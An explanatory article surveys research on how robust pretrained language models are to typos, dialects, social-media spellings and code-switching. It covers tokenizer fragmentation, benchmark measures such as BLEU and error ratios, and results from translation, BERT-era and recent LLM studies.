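# Robustness of pretrained language models to dialect, typos and naturally occurring noisy text

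## What are dialect, typos and noisy text, and how does a language model read them?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next words or fill in missing ones. Such models now translate, answer questions, sort messages and hold conversations. Their developers test them mostly on edited prose in the standard variety of a language, but people also make typos, write in dialect, use text-message spelling and mix languages. The closer a model's performance on such writing is to its performance on edited prose, the more robust the model is.

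The usual standard of comparison for English is Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach and most edited American text uses. Joshi, Dabre and colleagues (2024) observe in *Natural Language Processing for Dialects of a Language* that the standard tests of English models consist mainly of SAE. A high score on those tests therefore doesn't show how well a model handles other varieties of English.

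### Four kinds of everyday writing

Everyday text departs from edited standard prose in at least four ways, and only the first consists of mistakes.

Typing and spelling errors are the familiar case, as in "I have to see the doctro tomorrow," where the writer typed two letters of "doctor" in the wrong order. Linguists distinguish a mistake, which comes from tiredness or carelessness, from an error, which comes from not knowing the correct form (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025, *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*). By this distinction, "doctro" is probably a mistake and "definately" an error. Most writers would accept a correction of either. Researchers either collect slips and irregular spellings that people produced (natural noise) or write a program that inserts them, for example by swapping neighbouring letters (synthetic noise).

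Social-media spellings such as "wooooow that was sooo good, c u 2nite" look similar but are deliberate. Stretched letters add emphasis, and "c u" saves keystrokes. Sperduti and Moreo list other motives, including showing that one belongs to a group and avoiding censorship. These conventions are looser than those of grammar, but readers share them, and correcting "sooo" to "so" would remove the emphasis.

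A dialect has its own grammar and vocabulary. For example, "I might could help you with that" is ordinary speech for some people in the southern United States and means roughly "I might be able to help you". Joshi and colleagues cite studies that also found this construction in Australia, New Zealand, Britain and Ireland. It follows a rule, since most speakers who use it put "might" first and would reject "could might". Researchers have tested African American English (AAE) more than any other English dialect. AAE is a rule-governed variety that many but not all African Americans speak, and some authors call it AAVE or AAL.

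The fourth kind is code-switching, sometimes called code-mixing, which is the use of two or more languages within one conversation or sentence. An example is "I told him que no tengo tiempo hoy" ("I told him that I have no time today"). Each half is correct in its own language, and the switch falls between two clauses. Bilingual speakers switch readily at some points in a sentence and avoid others, so code-switching too follows rules.

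The boundaries between the four are not sharp. "Workin" could be a missed key, a casual spelling or an attempt to write down a pronunciation, and a reader cannot tell which from the letters alone. Standard English also allows more than one spelling of some words, such as "labor" and "labour". Computer scientists often use "noise" for any non-standard spelling, which conflicts with sociolinguists' view that variants are not errors.

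### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

How a model handles these kinds of text depends first on the text it was trained on. Nearly all current language models begin with pretraining, in which developers train a neural network on a huge corpus with a task that needs no human labels. Many early robustness studies examined BERT, a Google model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained it on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, both largely edited text. They picked 15% of the tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on either side. GPT-type models instead learn to predict the next token from the ones before it.

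Developers can then apply the pretrained network to a task through fine-tuning or prompting. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, illustrate both with a comment from a travel website: "I love the food here. It's amazing!" The task is to sort such comments into positive, negative and neutral. In fine-tuning, the developer puts a small classifier on top of the network and continues the training on comments that people have already labelled. In prompting, the network's weights (its learned numbers) stay the same. The developer either appends "I'm" to the comment and checks whether the model continues with something like "happy", or describes the task in words and asks for the label.

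Prompting became a serious alternative to fine-tuning with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model either an instruction alone (zero-shot) or an instruction with worked examples, typically 10 to 100 of them (few-shot). The choice between prompting and fine-tuning matters for robustness because a fine-tuned model adapts to the particular texts in its labelled set. Brown and colleagues list poor performance outside that set among the main risks of fine-tuning. Like GPT-3 and fine-tuned models, today's chat assistants are pretrained language models. After pretraining, they are trained further on instructions and answers, and people use them by prompting.

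### How a tokenizer splits a word

Most of these models read text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into these tokens. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and the model uses that number to look up a vector, a list of values it learned for the token during training. The model computes with these vectors, so it does not use the letters inside a token directly.

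Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step. To build the vocabulary, the method splits a training corpus into bytes (for English, in effect, single characters). It then merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token and repeats, keeping a list of the merges in order. To read a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the merges in that order, so frequent words become single tokens while rare ones stay split into several.

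A small example shows how a typo changes the way a word is split. Suppose the merges are, in order, c+t, o+r, d+o, r+o, do+ct and doct+or. Applied to "doctor", they build "ct", "or" and "do", then "doct", and finally the whole word. In "doctro" the last two letters are swapped, so r+o applies instead of o+r. Without "or", the last merge can't apply, and the word stays split into "doct" and "ro".

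The tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o produces exactly that split. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, compared 14 widely used tokenizers and printed what several of them do with this very typo. Four of the results, without the marks for spaces and word parts, are these:

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | doctor | doct + ro |
| Llama 3.2 (Meta) | doctor | do + ct + ro |
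| Multilingual BERT (Google) | doctor | doc + tro |
| ByT5 (Google) | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

With the first three tokenizers, swapping two letters replaces the single token for "doctor" with two or three other tokens. ByT5 works on bytes, so the typo only changes the order of two of the word's six tokens. However, a byte-level model needs many more tokens for the same sentence.

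Splitting a word into pieces is normal and often useful. BERT's tokenizer splits "communicates" into "communicate" and the ending "s", and the model can reuse what it learned about both. But the pieces of a misspelled word may be unrelated to its meaning. The same tokenizer splits "natuee", a typo for "nature", into "nat", "ue" and "e", and *Noisy Text Data* (2020) points out that "nat" is itself a word for a supporter of national independence. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is one token, while the typo "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". It takes experiments to find out whether a model can still recover the intended word from such pieces.

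The vocabulary also depends on the text from which the tokenizer learned it. Altıntaş and colleagues note that "teh" may well have its own token if that text came from the open web, where the typo is common. A tokenizer trained only on edited prose would probably split it. Even a correctly spelled word may have no token sequence. In one of their examples, multilingual BERT replaces the Turkish word "ineğin" ("the cow's") with a placeholder for unknown text, but splits the misspelling "inekin" into two ordinary pieces.

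Fragmentation is mainly a problem of unusual spelling, so it affects some of the four kinds of writing more than others. A tokenizer breaks up "doctro" and "wooooow", but it treats "I might could help you with that" much like any other English sentence, because the words are all common and spelled as usual. If a model handles that sentence badly, the more likely reason is that those words seldom appeared in that order in its training data. Some typos don't cause fragmentation either. Typing "weak" for "week" swaps one whole token for another, leaving a real word with the wrong meaning.

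### Benchmarks and distribution shift

Researchers test models for errors using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with agreed answers and a scoring rule. Two benchmarks appear repeatedly in the older research.

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines existing datasets into a benchmark of nine English tasks. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a line from a film review is positive or negative, whether two sentences mean the same, and whether one sentence follows from another. The overall score is the simple average of the nine task scores. BERT scored 80.5 in 2018, compared with 72.8 for the first GPT model, and researchers have long since moved to harder tests. Most of the texts come from news, Wikipedia, books and reviews, although one task uses questions that people typed into the website Quora.

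BLEU is a score for machine translation, which researchers at IBM introduced in 2002. It compares a system's output with one or more human translations and counts what share of the output's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also appears in the human version. If p₁ to p₄ stand for these shares, then

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where B is a penalty for output that is too short. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. Suppose the human translation is "The doctor will see you tomorrow" and the system writes "The doctor sees you tomorrow". Four of its five words match, and two of its four word pairs, but none of its three-word sequences, although most readers would accept the sentence. BLEU means little for a single sentence for this reason, and researchers compute it over a whole test set.

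A benchmark score predicts performance on other text only if that text is similar to the benchmark's. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift. GLUE includes a mild case in MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. MNLI draws on ten sources, including fiction, government reports and transcribed speech. One part of the test comes from the same sources as the training data, and another part comes from different ones. The larger of the two BERT models that Devlin and colleagues tested scored 86.7% on the matched part and 85.9% on the mismatched part, so the change of source lowered its score by less than one point. Dialect and typos are a different kind of shift, in the form of the language. They can arise at either stage of training. For example, a model may have been pretrained on plenty of informal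 writing and then trained for its task only on polished reviews.

Texts from different sources differ in topic as well as wording, so researchers who want to isolate the effect of form rewrite the same test items. Such a controlled change to the input is called a perturbation, and it is label-preserving if the correct answer stays the same. Changing "doctor" to "doctro" in a film review is label-preserving, but shortening "can't" to "can" may reverse the meaning of the sentence. When every item exists in two forms, such as SAE and AAE, the result is a parallel test set. If the rewriting kept the meaning, the difference between the scores on the two versions reflects only the form.

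### Three ways to state a drop

The same pair of scores can look harmless or alarming. Take an invented classifier that labels 95% of standard sentences correctly and 92% of the same sentences with typos. The absolute drop is the first score minus the second, 3 points. The relative drop divides those 3 points by the original 95 and comes to about 3%. The error ratio looks at the failures instead: out of 1,000 sentences the classifier used to get 50 wrong and now gets 80 wrong, and 80 divided by 50 is 1.6. It makes 60% more errors. A second invented classifier, which starts from a much lower score, shows how far the measures can part company:

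| | Standard text | With typos | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 95% | 92% | 3 points | 3.2% | 1.60 |
| Classifier B | 60% | 57% | 3 points | 5.0% | 1.08 |

A is more robust by relative drop, but B is far more robust by error ratio. The two measures can also give different impressions of real results. Zheng and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, correctly spelled questions that they had cut into single characters. Its accuracy on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, fell from 97.0% to 89.6%. That is a relative drop of under 8%, but the error rate more than tripled, from 3.0% to 10.4%.

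An error ratio comes closest to what users notice, which is how often the system fails, but it is erratic when errors are rare. A fall in accuracy from 99.9% to 99.7% triples the errors while adding only two per thousand sentences. Relative drops help to compare models that start from different levels, which is why Altıntaş and colleagues report them. They can also make a weak model look robust. In that study, the tokenizer with the smallest average relative drop, 17%, belonged to the model with the lowest accuracy on the unaltered questions, 76% against an average of 84%. Reporting both original scores is safest, because readers can calculate all three measures from them.

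A fall in BLEU can be reported only as an absolute or relative change. A BLEU score of 30 does not mean that 70% of the translation is wrong, so there is no error rate from which to calculate a ratio.

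## How much do typos and misspellings hurt, and why?

Typos have reduced language systems' scores by anything from almost nothing to more than half. Much of that range comes from test design. Some researchers altered one word per sentence and others nearly every word, and some picked errors at random while others searched for the most damaging ones. The effect also depends on the task, since a model can often judge the tone of a misspelled review when it would fail a misspelled mathematics problem.

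### Translation systems in 2017

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three systems on translating sentences from TED talks from French, German or Czech into English. The systems were trained only on sentences paired with translations, so they were not pretrained language models. Nematus split words into byte-pair tokens, char2char processed text one character at a time, and charCNN kept words as its units but computed each word's vector from its letters.

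The researchers inserted four kinds of synthetic noise. Swapping two inner letters turns "noise" into "nosie", shuffling all the inner letters gives "nisoe", shuffling the whole word gives "iones", and hitting a neighbouring key gives "noide". They applied each kind to every word long enough for it.

Natural noise was harder to get, because they had no collection of misspelled sentences with translations. They built a table of errors that people had really made and used it to corrupt the TED talks. The French errors came from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history, the German ones from Wikipedia and from texts by language learners, and the Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers. Whenever a word in a test sentence had a known error in the table, they replaced the word with that error. These are the BLEU scores for French and German:

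| System | Clean text | Natural errors | Swapped letters | Neighbouring key | Whole word shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 17.42 | 10.52 | 8.26 | 1.71 |
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 14.02 | 9.25 | 6.40 | 1.02 |
| German, char2char | 29.97 | 12.68 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 0.28 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 10.68 | 3.39 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Natural errors lowered the French system's score by 25 points, a relative drop of 59%. Across all three languages, the relative drop was between 56% and 69%.

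These tests contained far more errors than almost anyone makes. The table of errors covered 41% of the words in the French test, 40% in the German and 51% in the Czech. The scores show that these systems broke down on badly misspelled text, but not how much an occasional typo would have hurt. Belinkov and Bisk did vary the share of altered words for German, and report substantial drops even from small amounts of noise. The columns are also hard to compare, because slips to a neighbouring key affected every word and natural errors affected only 40–51%, which may be part of why natural errors look milder.

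Human readers cope with misspellings much better than models do. A German speaker had no trouble translating a passage they had never seen, even though the inner letters of its words were shuffled, while the translation system Nematus copied most of the words into its English output unchanged.

The researchers also tried correcting the spelling before translating with Google Translate, accepting the first suggestion from Google's spell-checker for each detected mistake. On French, natural errors had lowered the BLEU score from 43.3 to 16.7, and correction raised it to 21.4, recovering less than a fifth of the loss. Correction recovered about a third of the loss on German, but on Czech it lowered the score further, from 12.3 to 11.2. Czech words have many inflected forms, so the checker often offered a long list of candidates.

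Training on noisy text worked better, but only for the kind of noise in the training data. After training on key slips, the French charCNN system scored 38.88 on key slips but only 16.86 on natural errors, no better than the system trained on clean text. After training on natural errors, it scored 36.00 on those and 6.61 on key slips. Some of the gain on natural errors may be memorisation, because the errors in the training and test text came from the same table.

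Synthetic noise prepared the system badly for real mistakes because none of the four methods used to generate it was designed to produce two common kinds of error. The researchers examined about 40 of the German errors. In a third, the writer had spelled the word by its sound, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" ("nevertheless"), and in another third, the writer had left out a letter, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren" ("to experience"). This is a problem for many later studies, which used programs to insert typos because real ones are expensive to collect.

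### BERT and its contemporaries

The first tests of BERT were discouraging, although pretraining on billions of words might have been expected to help a model guess a damaged word from its context. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and it reached 92.9% accuracy on clean text. To find which words mattered most, they computed a gradient for each word, which measures how strongly a small change to the word's vector would change the model's error on that sentence. A word with a large gradient, such as "inspire" in a sentence about an inspiring subject, carries much of the evidence for the answer.

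A single typo lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0% when it was in the word with the largest gradient, to 86.1% when it was in a random word, and to 91.7% when it was in the word with the smallest gradient. The typo in a random word almost doubled the error rate, from 7.1% to 13.9%.

These figures are close to a worst case, however. For each chosen word, the program tried several typos and stopped as soon as one changed the model's answer. If none did, it kept the most harmful one and moved on to the next word. With up to ten typos in random words, accuracy fell to 39.3%. Guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so the program must have been selecting typos that turned right answers into wrong ones, which ordinary typing does not do.

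Sun and colleagues also compared types of typo. Hitting a wrong key did the most damage and inserting an extra letter the least. They put this down to BERT's tokenizer, which often leaves most of a word intact when a letter is added at the end. For example, it splits "robustnesss" into "robust", "ness" and "s".

Typos hurt question answering far more than sentiment analysis. In the SQuAD test, the model answers a question by picking out text from a passage. One typo in a random word of the question cut the share of exactly correct answers from 80.4% to 35.6%, and one in the most informative word cut it to 23.6%. Exact match is a harsh measure because one extra word makes an answer wrong. A score that gives partial credit for overlapping words fell less, from 88.2 to 60.5 with a typo in a random word and to 45.9 with one in the most informative word.

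People were less likely to notice the typos that confused BERT most. Ten volunteers had three seconds per sentence to spot a typo. They found at least one in 46 of 100 sentences when five typos were in random words, but in only 19 when the five were in the most informative words. The researchers suggest that readers notice typos in very common words, such as "ut" for "it", which hardly affected the model.

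*Noisy Text Data* tested the average case instead, replacing a fixed share of all characters, chosen at random, with neighbouring keys. It measured BERT on two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, and on STS-B, where the task is to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. The second column of the table shows how many five-letter words would, by calculation, contain at least one error at each rate. The other columns give the F1 score (a measure of classification quality) for the reviews and the correlation with human ratings for STS-B.

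| Characters replaced | Five-letter words affected | SST-2 | IMDB | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| 2.5% | 12% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 23% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 41% | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 67% | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.29 |

The second column matters because even a low rate of character errors can damage many words. Replacing 10% of characters damages about as many words as the natural errors in Belinkov and Bisk's study. The first noisy row is closer to careless typing, and scores there fell by 3 to 8 points. Both the fine-tuning data and the test data contained the noise, so BERT could get used to it but also had to learn the task from worse examples. The scores mix these two effects.

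Moradi and Samwald (2021) widened the comparison to four models and five tasks in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*. They tested BERT; RoBERTa, which has nearly the same design as BERT but was pretrained on more data; XLNet, which learned to predict words in varying orders; and ELMo, an older and smaller model that builds its word vectors from characters. The tasks were classifying questions, classifying sentiment, finding names in news stories, rating the similarity of sentences and answering questions. They fine-tuned each model on clean text and then tested it on texts with one to four changes.

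With one character-level change per text, BERT lost 9.8 to 17.4 points depending on the task, averaged over seven kinds of change. RoBERTa had more pretraining data but lost just as much, 10.4 to 18.4 points, although it still had the highest scores overall. Additional typos hurt less than the first. On question classification, BERT lost 15.8 points with one change and 18.3 with up to four.

Replacing words with common misspellings from a Wikipedia list did the most damage. It lowered RoBERTa's score on question classification from 93.1 to 60.5, while inserting a random letter lowered it only to 79.2. This is puzzling because common misspellings are the ones a model is most likely to have seen in pretraining, so they should be the easiest to handle. The choice of words may explain the result. The other methods change a random word, often a short and unimportant one, while the list contains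 words that people find hard to spell, and these may matter more to the meaning. In one example, the program changed a question about the length of Alaska's coastline to read "lenght" and "caostline", and RoBERTa answered as if the question asked for a state.

To check that the changes were fair, the researchers showed samples to 20 people. For the kinds of change that should not affect meaning, including all the typos, the participants judged 94% of the samples understandable and unchanged in meaning. But the participants, unlike the models, saw the original text next to each altered version.

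### Typo tests in 2025 and 2026

Few people would now fine-tune a model like BERT for a new product. Recent tests use prompted models, which were trained on far more web text, typos included. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. The largest has 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Other researchers have tested the leading commercial models.

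Researchers wrote a program that imitates typing mistakes on the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. It replaces a letter with a neighbouring key, adds a letter, drops one, or swaps two that a typist would hit with different hands. Longer words get more typos, and the program leaves numbers alone so that it doesn't change the answer to a sum. English speakers judged 10 of 15 sentences with these typos natural, compared with about 5 of 15 when the program ignored the keyboard layout. The researchers added 10, 40 or 70 typos per 100 words to the test items but none to the instructions.

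At the lowest typo rate, the Qwen models' scores hardly changed on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from just over 50% to about 45% on Belebele, a reading test with four answer choices. Mathematics scores fell further as the rate rose. On MGSM, a set of school-level word problems, the instruction-tuned Gemma models' scores fell from about 48% on clean text to 33% with 40 typos per 100 words. On problems from AIME, a much harder mathematics competition, the Qwen models' accuracy also generally fell as the typo rate rose.

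A likely reason is that a word problem leaves little to spare. Misreading "fewer" or "each" ruins the answer, while a model can often decide whether one sentence follows from another without every word. But the contrast is weaker than it looks. For one model, the 4-billion-weight instruction-tuned Gemma, Zhao and colleagues compared three sources of typos in four languages:

| Typos per 100 words | Source of the typos | Inference (XNLI) | Mathematics (MGSM) |
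|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Keyboard simulation | 55.8% | 53.8% |
| 10 | Wikipedia edits | 57.7% | 53.3% |
| 10 | Simulation without keyboard layout | 56.3% | 46.9% |
| 70 | Keyboard simulation | 43.2% | 38.8% |
| 70 | Wikipedia edits | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| 70 | Simulation without keyboard layout | 40.7% | 12.0% |

As simulated keyboard typos increased from 10 to 70, accuracy fell by 12.6 points on inference and 15.0 on mathematics, which is not a large difference. The inference test, XNLI, has only three possible answers, so a model that guessed would get a third right. The model's lead over guessing shrank from 22 points to 10. Guessing is little help in mathematics, where the model must produce the number itself. Inference is therefore robust to a few typos but not to many.

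The table also shows that the source of the typos matters a lot. With 70 typos per 100 words, the model solved 38.8% of the mathematics problems when the keyboard program made the errors and 16.4% when they came from Wikipedia's edit history. Part of this gap arises because the Wikipedia collection includes some edits that replace a word with one of a different meaning, which are not really typos. Even so, simulated typos that look natural to human judges can be much easier for a model to handle than errors people made.

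Typos hurt English less than most of the other languages tested. With 10 typos per 100 words, the Gemma models' average score over all tasks rose from 56.4 to 57.5 in English, probably by chance, but fell from 57.3 to 50.5 in Russian. The Qwen models' average fell from 38.3 to 31.6 in Bengali. An English-only test would have missed most of these drops. The researchers link the pattern to the amount of training data and to the Latin script, though Russian has plenty of data.

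A single typing slip in Japanese can replace a whole word, an error that keyboard simulations for alphabets cannot reproduce. Most people type Japanese by entering the sound of a word in Latin letters, which a program called an input method editor then converts into Japanese script. If someone types "sanka" ("participation") as "sanak", the editor may produce "三亜k", which means nothing.

Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, simulated typing errors in 384 multiple-choice questions and tested 11 models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 60.9% on clean questions, 56.2% with transposed keys and 54.2% with wrong keys. Accuracy fell most on questions of everyday common sense, from 84.7% to 73.0% with wrong keys, which raised the error rate by three quarters. On questions about Japanese culture,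 accuracy was only 41.8% without typing errors, so it had less room to fall.

Three other kinds of error barely changed the average score: choosing a wrong word with the same sound, typing an English word while the editor was in Japanese mode, and using the wide forms of Latin letters and digits. This is weak evidence that models cope well with such errors, because the program could insert the first only in words on a prepared list, and the other two only in questions that contained Latin letters or digits. On the common-sense questions, several models scored exactly the same with each of the three errors as on clean text, which suggests that many questions had not changed.

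### Do typos hurt because they break up tokens?

The usual explanation for these drops is fragmentation, the splitting of a misspelled word into unrelated tokens. *Noisy Text Data* attributes BERT's failures to fragmentation, and Sun and colleagues give the example of "inspird", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "ins", "pi" and "rd". These examples show that fragmentation occurs alongside errors, but they don't establish that it causes them.

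The early tests of the idea were weak. *Noisy Text Data* tried BERT with two other tokenizers, and BERT's scores on noisy text got worse. But the paper did not retrain BERT from scratch, so the input contained tokens BERT had never learned, and its STS-B score on clean text dropped as well, from 0.89 to 0.73 or less. Sun and colleagues tested their typos on two older classifiers that don't use BERT's word pieces. One typo lowered these classifiers' scores by about 6 points, compared with more than 20 for BERT. However, the program had chosen those typos to mislead BERT, so they were bound to affect other models less.

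Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) provide better evidence in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*. They counted how many tokens must be added, removed or replaced to turn the clean token sequence into the noisy one. For each of five tokenizers, this number was 6 to 10 times larger when 10% of characters were replaced than when 10% of words were deleted. Some of that gap arises because replacing 10% of characters damages far more than 10% of words. The difference per edit is smaller but still clear. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a whole word altered 1.0 to 1.7.

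Performance followed the same order. Nine sentence-embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors so that similar meanings get similar vectors, were tested on the similarity test STS-B. They kept 87–89% of their score with 10% of words missing, but only 51–63% with 10% of characters replaced. Models that shared a tokenizer also reacted more alike to character noise than models with different tokenizers, as expected if the tokenizer were part of the cause.

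The harm an error does depends on more than the number of tokens it alters. When Tao and colleagues compared edits that changed the same number of tokens, a word edit moved the model's internal representation about three times as far as a character edit. A misspelled "not" still leaves clues to its meaning that deleting the word would remove.

Typos hurt even models that read single characters, which have no larger tokens to fragment. Tao and colleagues trained one such model, CANINE, in the same way as three models with ordinary tokenizers. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE lost 30% of its clean score and the others lost 47% on average, so avoiding fragmentation may have removed only about a third of the damage. The estimate is rough, since CANINE's original pretraining also differed from that of the other models.

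The older experiments fit this. In the 2017 translation tests, char2char, which also worked on single characters, still lost 58% of its BLEU score on German text with natural errors, while Nematus, which used byte-pair tokens, lost 69%. Among the four models that Moradi and Samwald tested, the character-based ELMo lost the least to character-level changes in every task. On question classification, for example, it lost 8.8 points and BERT lost 15.8. ELMo started from a lower score and has a different design, so working on characters may not be the only reason it lost less.

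The opposite experiment keeps the spelling correct but breaks up the tokens. A tokenizer always cuts a given word the same way, but the vocabulary usually allows other cuts, so "cat" could also be "c" and "at". Zheng and colleagues randomly cut text into smaller pieces than usual and gave it to three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5 kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1 kept 87.7% and OLMo-2 kept 73.1%. With every word cut into single characters, the models kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively.

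For Qwen, this is strong evidence against the simple version of the explanation. The model lost less than a tenth of its performance when the whole question was split into unusual tokens, so it can evidently put words back together from pieces it never saw in that combination. OLMo-2 lost more than a quarter, so fragmentation can still substantially hurt a weaker model. All three models also did worse the more finely the researchers cut the text. The experiment doesn't reproduce everything a typo does, because the pieces of a recut "inspire" still contain the right letters in the right order. With "inspird", a model has to reassemble the word and also work out which letter is wrong.

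The models' responses to the recut text suggest that the two problems are related. Models that had only been pretrained continued it with garbled writing such as "haviin gauests at your hoome", as though the prompt had been full of misspellings. Instruction-tuned models answered the same prompts fluently. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both kinds of model understand the recut words but treat them as misspelled, and that instruction tuning teaches a model to answer a prompt without imitating its style. If they are right, some failures on misspelled text, at least in models without instruction tuning, occur because the model imitates the misspellings and not because it fails to understand them.

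Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, compared recut text and typos in OLMo-2-7B at successive points in its pretraining. They gave the model programming problems in normal form, recut and with typos, and measured how far each change shifted its internal vectors. For recut text the shift became much smaller as pretraining went on, but did not disappear. With both kinds of change the average shift levelled off in every layer except the last, where it grew. The model had learned to treat different cuts of a word as nearly the same, although its tokenizer had produced only the standard one. Typos followed a similar course, which hints at a shared mechanism, but for typos the researchers measured the shift in vectors, not a loss of accuracy. In a separate test, recutting a problem sometimes led the model to a correct program that it had missed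 with the standard tokens.

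## Is social-media writing harder for models than misspelled text?

Older models handled social-media posts badly, even though the posts contain far fewer misspelled words than the sentences that translation systems failed on in 2017. Much of the trouble came from vocabulary and informal style, which correcting the spelling does not change. Recent models can usually handle altered spellings but do worse with new or rare words.

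Michel and Neubig (2018), in *MTNT*, illustrate the mixture with a sentence they wrote themselves, which contains a hashtag, the typo "actualy", a half-hidden swear word, stray capitals ("hARD"), "tbh" for "to be honest" and an emoji. In May 2018, Google Translate turned "tbh" into a meaningless "hb" and "is actualy" into the French for "is in the process of". Only "actualy" is a plain mistake. Most of the rest is deliberate, like "wanna", "l8" for "late" or a missing full stop, and programs that insert typos produce hardly any of these deliberate variations.

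### Translating Reddit comments

Michel and Neubig built a translation test set, also called MTNT, from English, French and Japanese comments on the discussion site Reddit. They first discarded comments with links, comments by bots and comments in the wrong language. They then looked for unusual comments by comparing the rest with typical training text for translation systems, such as news and parliamentary debates. An English or French comment had to contain at least one word absent from that text. A comment in any of the three languages also had to contain a line that a simple language model rated less probable than 99% of the sentences in that text.

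The researchers then removed the most and least extreme comments, drew 15,000 per language at random and sent them to professional translators. After checking the results by hand, they had about 1,000 test sentences for each translation direction. Because of the filter, MTNT tests odd comments rather than average ones. Even so, the spelling checker Grammarly flagged only 2.2 errors per 100 words in the English comments, compared with 0.2 in a standard news test.

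These are the BLEU scores of the systems that Michel and Neubig trained, which were not pretrained language models:

| Direction | Standard test | Reddit comments | Reddit comments, after fine-tuning on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 33.5 (news) | 21.8 | 29.7 |
| French to English | 28.9 (news) | 23.3 | 30.3 |
| English to Japanese | 14.5 (TED talks) | 9.0 | 12.5 |
| Japanese to English | 13.3 (TED talks) | 6.7 | 9.8 |

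The English-to-French system lost 35% of its score on MTNT, which has about one misspelling in every 46 words. Belinkov and Bisk's French system lost 59%, but on text with 41% of the words misspelled. Spelling errors therefore probably explain only a small part of the drop on MTNT. How much each of the other causes contributed is unknown, since MTNT's Reddit comments also differ from news in topic. *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) points out that no cleaned-up versions of the comments exist for comparison.

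Some of the worst translations came from sentences without any misspellings. One French writer asked, "Moi faire la gueule dans le métro me manque, c'est grave ?", which means "I miss sulking in the underground, is that bad?" The system's translation began "I do not know what is going on in the metro", evidently because it had not learned the colloquial phrase "faire la gueule" ("to sulk"). In another comment, it translated the Reddit term "upvotes" as "Yupvoots". Its output was also too formal, with too few contractions such as "I'm" in English and too few uses of the informal "tu" ("you") in French.

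Fine-tuning on other Reddit comments recovered about two thirds of the loss in English-to-French translation and all of it in French-to-English. This suggests much of the problem was unfamiliar style and vocabulary, although the sentence about sulking was still mistranslated.

A 2019 competition was based on MTNT, and its organisers collected new test comments in the same way. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2019) reports 23 entries from 11 teams. The best French-to-English entry, by Naver Labs Europe, scored 47.9 BLEU, against 25.6 for the organisers' baseline. Professional translators gave its output an average of 85 points out of 100.

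Much of this progress came from general improvements in translation systems. One team's model beat the baseline by more than 10 BLEU points before fine-tuning on Reddit comments, which added only about 2 more. The winning team gained over 5 points by removing faulty sentence pairs from its training data.

Words in capitals confused some systems, so the winners converted all text to lower case and marked the original capitals with separate tags. A team from the Japanese company NTT had its system copy emoji and emoticons unchanged, which gained up to 1.4 points. In English-to-Japanese translation, NTT's system came second to the winner's on BLEU, but the translators preferred it. Li and colleagues found that NTT's system produced more colloquial phrases, although still fewer than people use on social media.

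### Rewriting posts in standard spelling

An older response is to change the posts instead of the model. Lexical normalisation replaces each non-standard word with its standard form, such as "u" with "you", before another program processes the text. *ÚFAL at MultiLexNorm 2021* (Samuel and Straka, 2021) describes the system that won a competition on 12 sets of social-media posts. Samuel and Straka marked one word at a time in a sentence and had ByT5, the byte-level model, write that word's standard form. Real examples were scarce, so they first trained ByT5 on Wikipedia sentences they had made informal, for instance by changing "people" to "ppl" in 39.7% of cases.

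The competition measured how much of the necessary correction a system achieved:

error reduction = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A is the share of words that are right after normalisation and A₀ is the share that was right already. In the English tweets about 7% of words needed changing, so A₀ was roughly 93%. The winning system's error reduction of 75.6% means that about 98% were right afterwards. Its average over all 12 sets was 67.3%, and the runner-up's was 53.6%.

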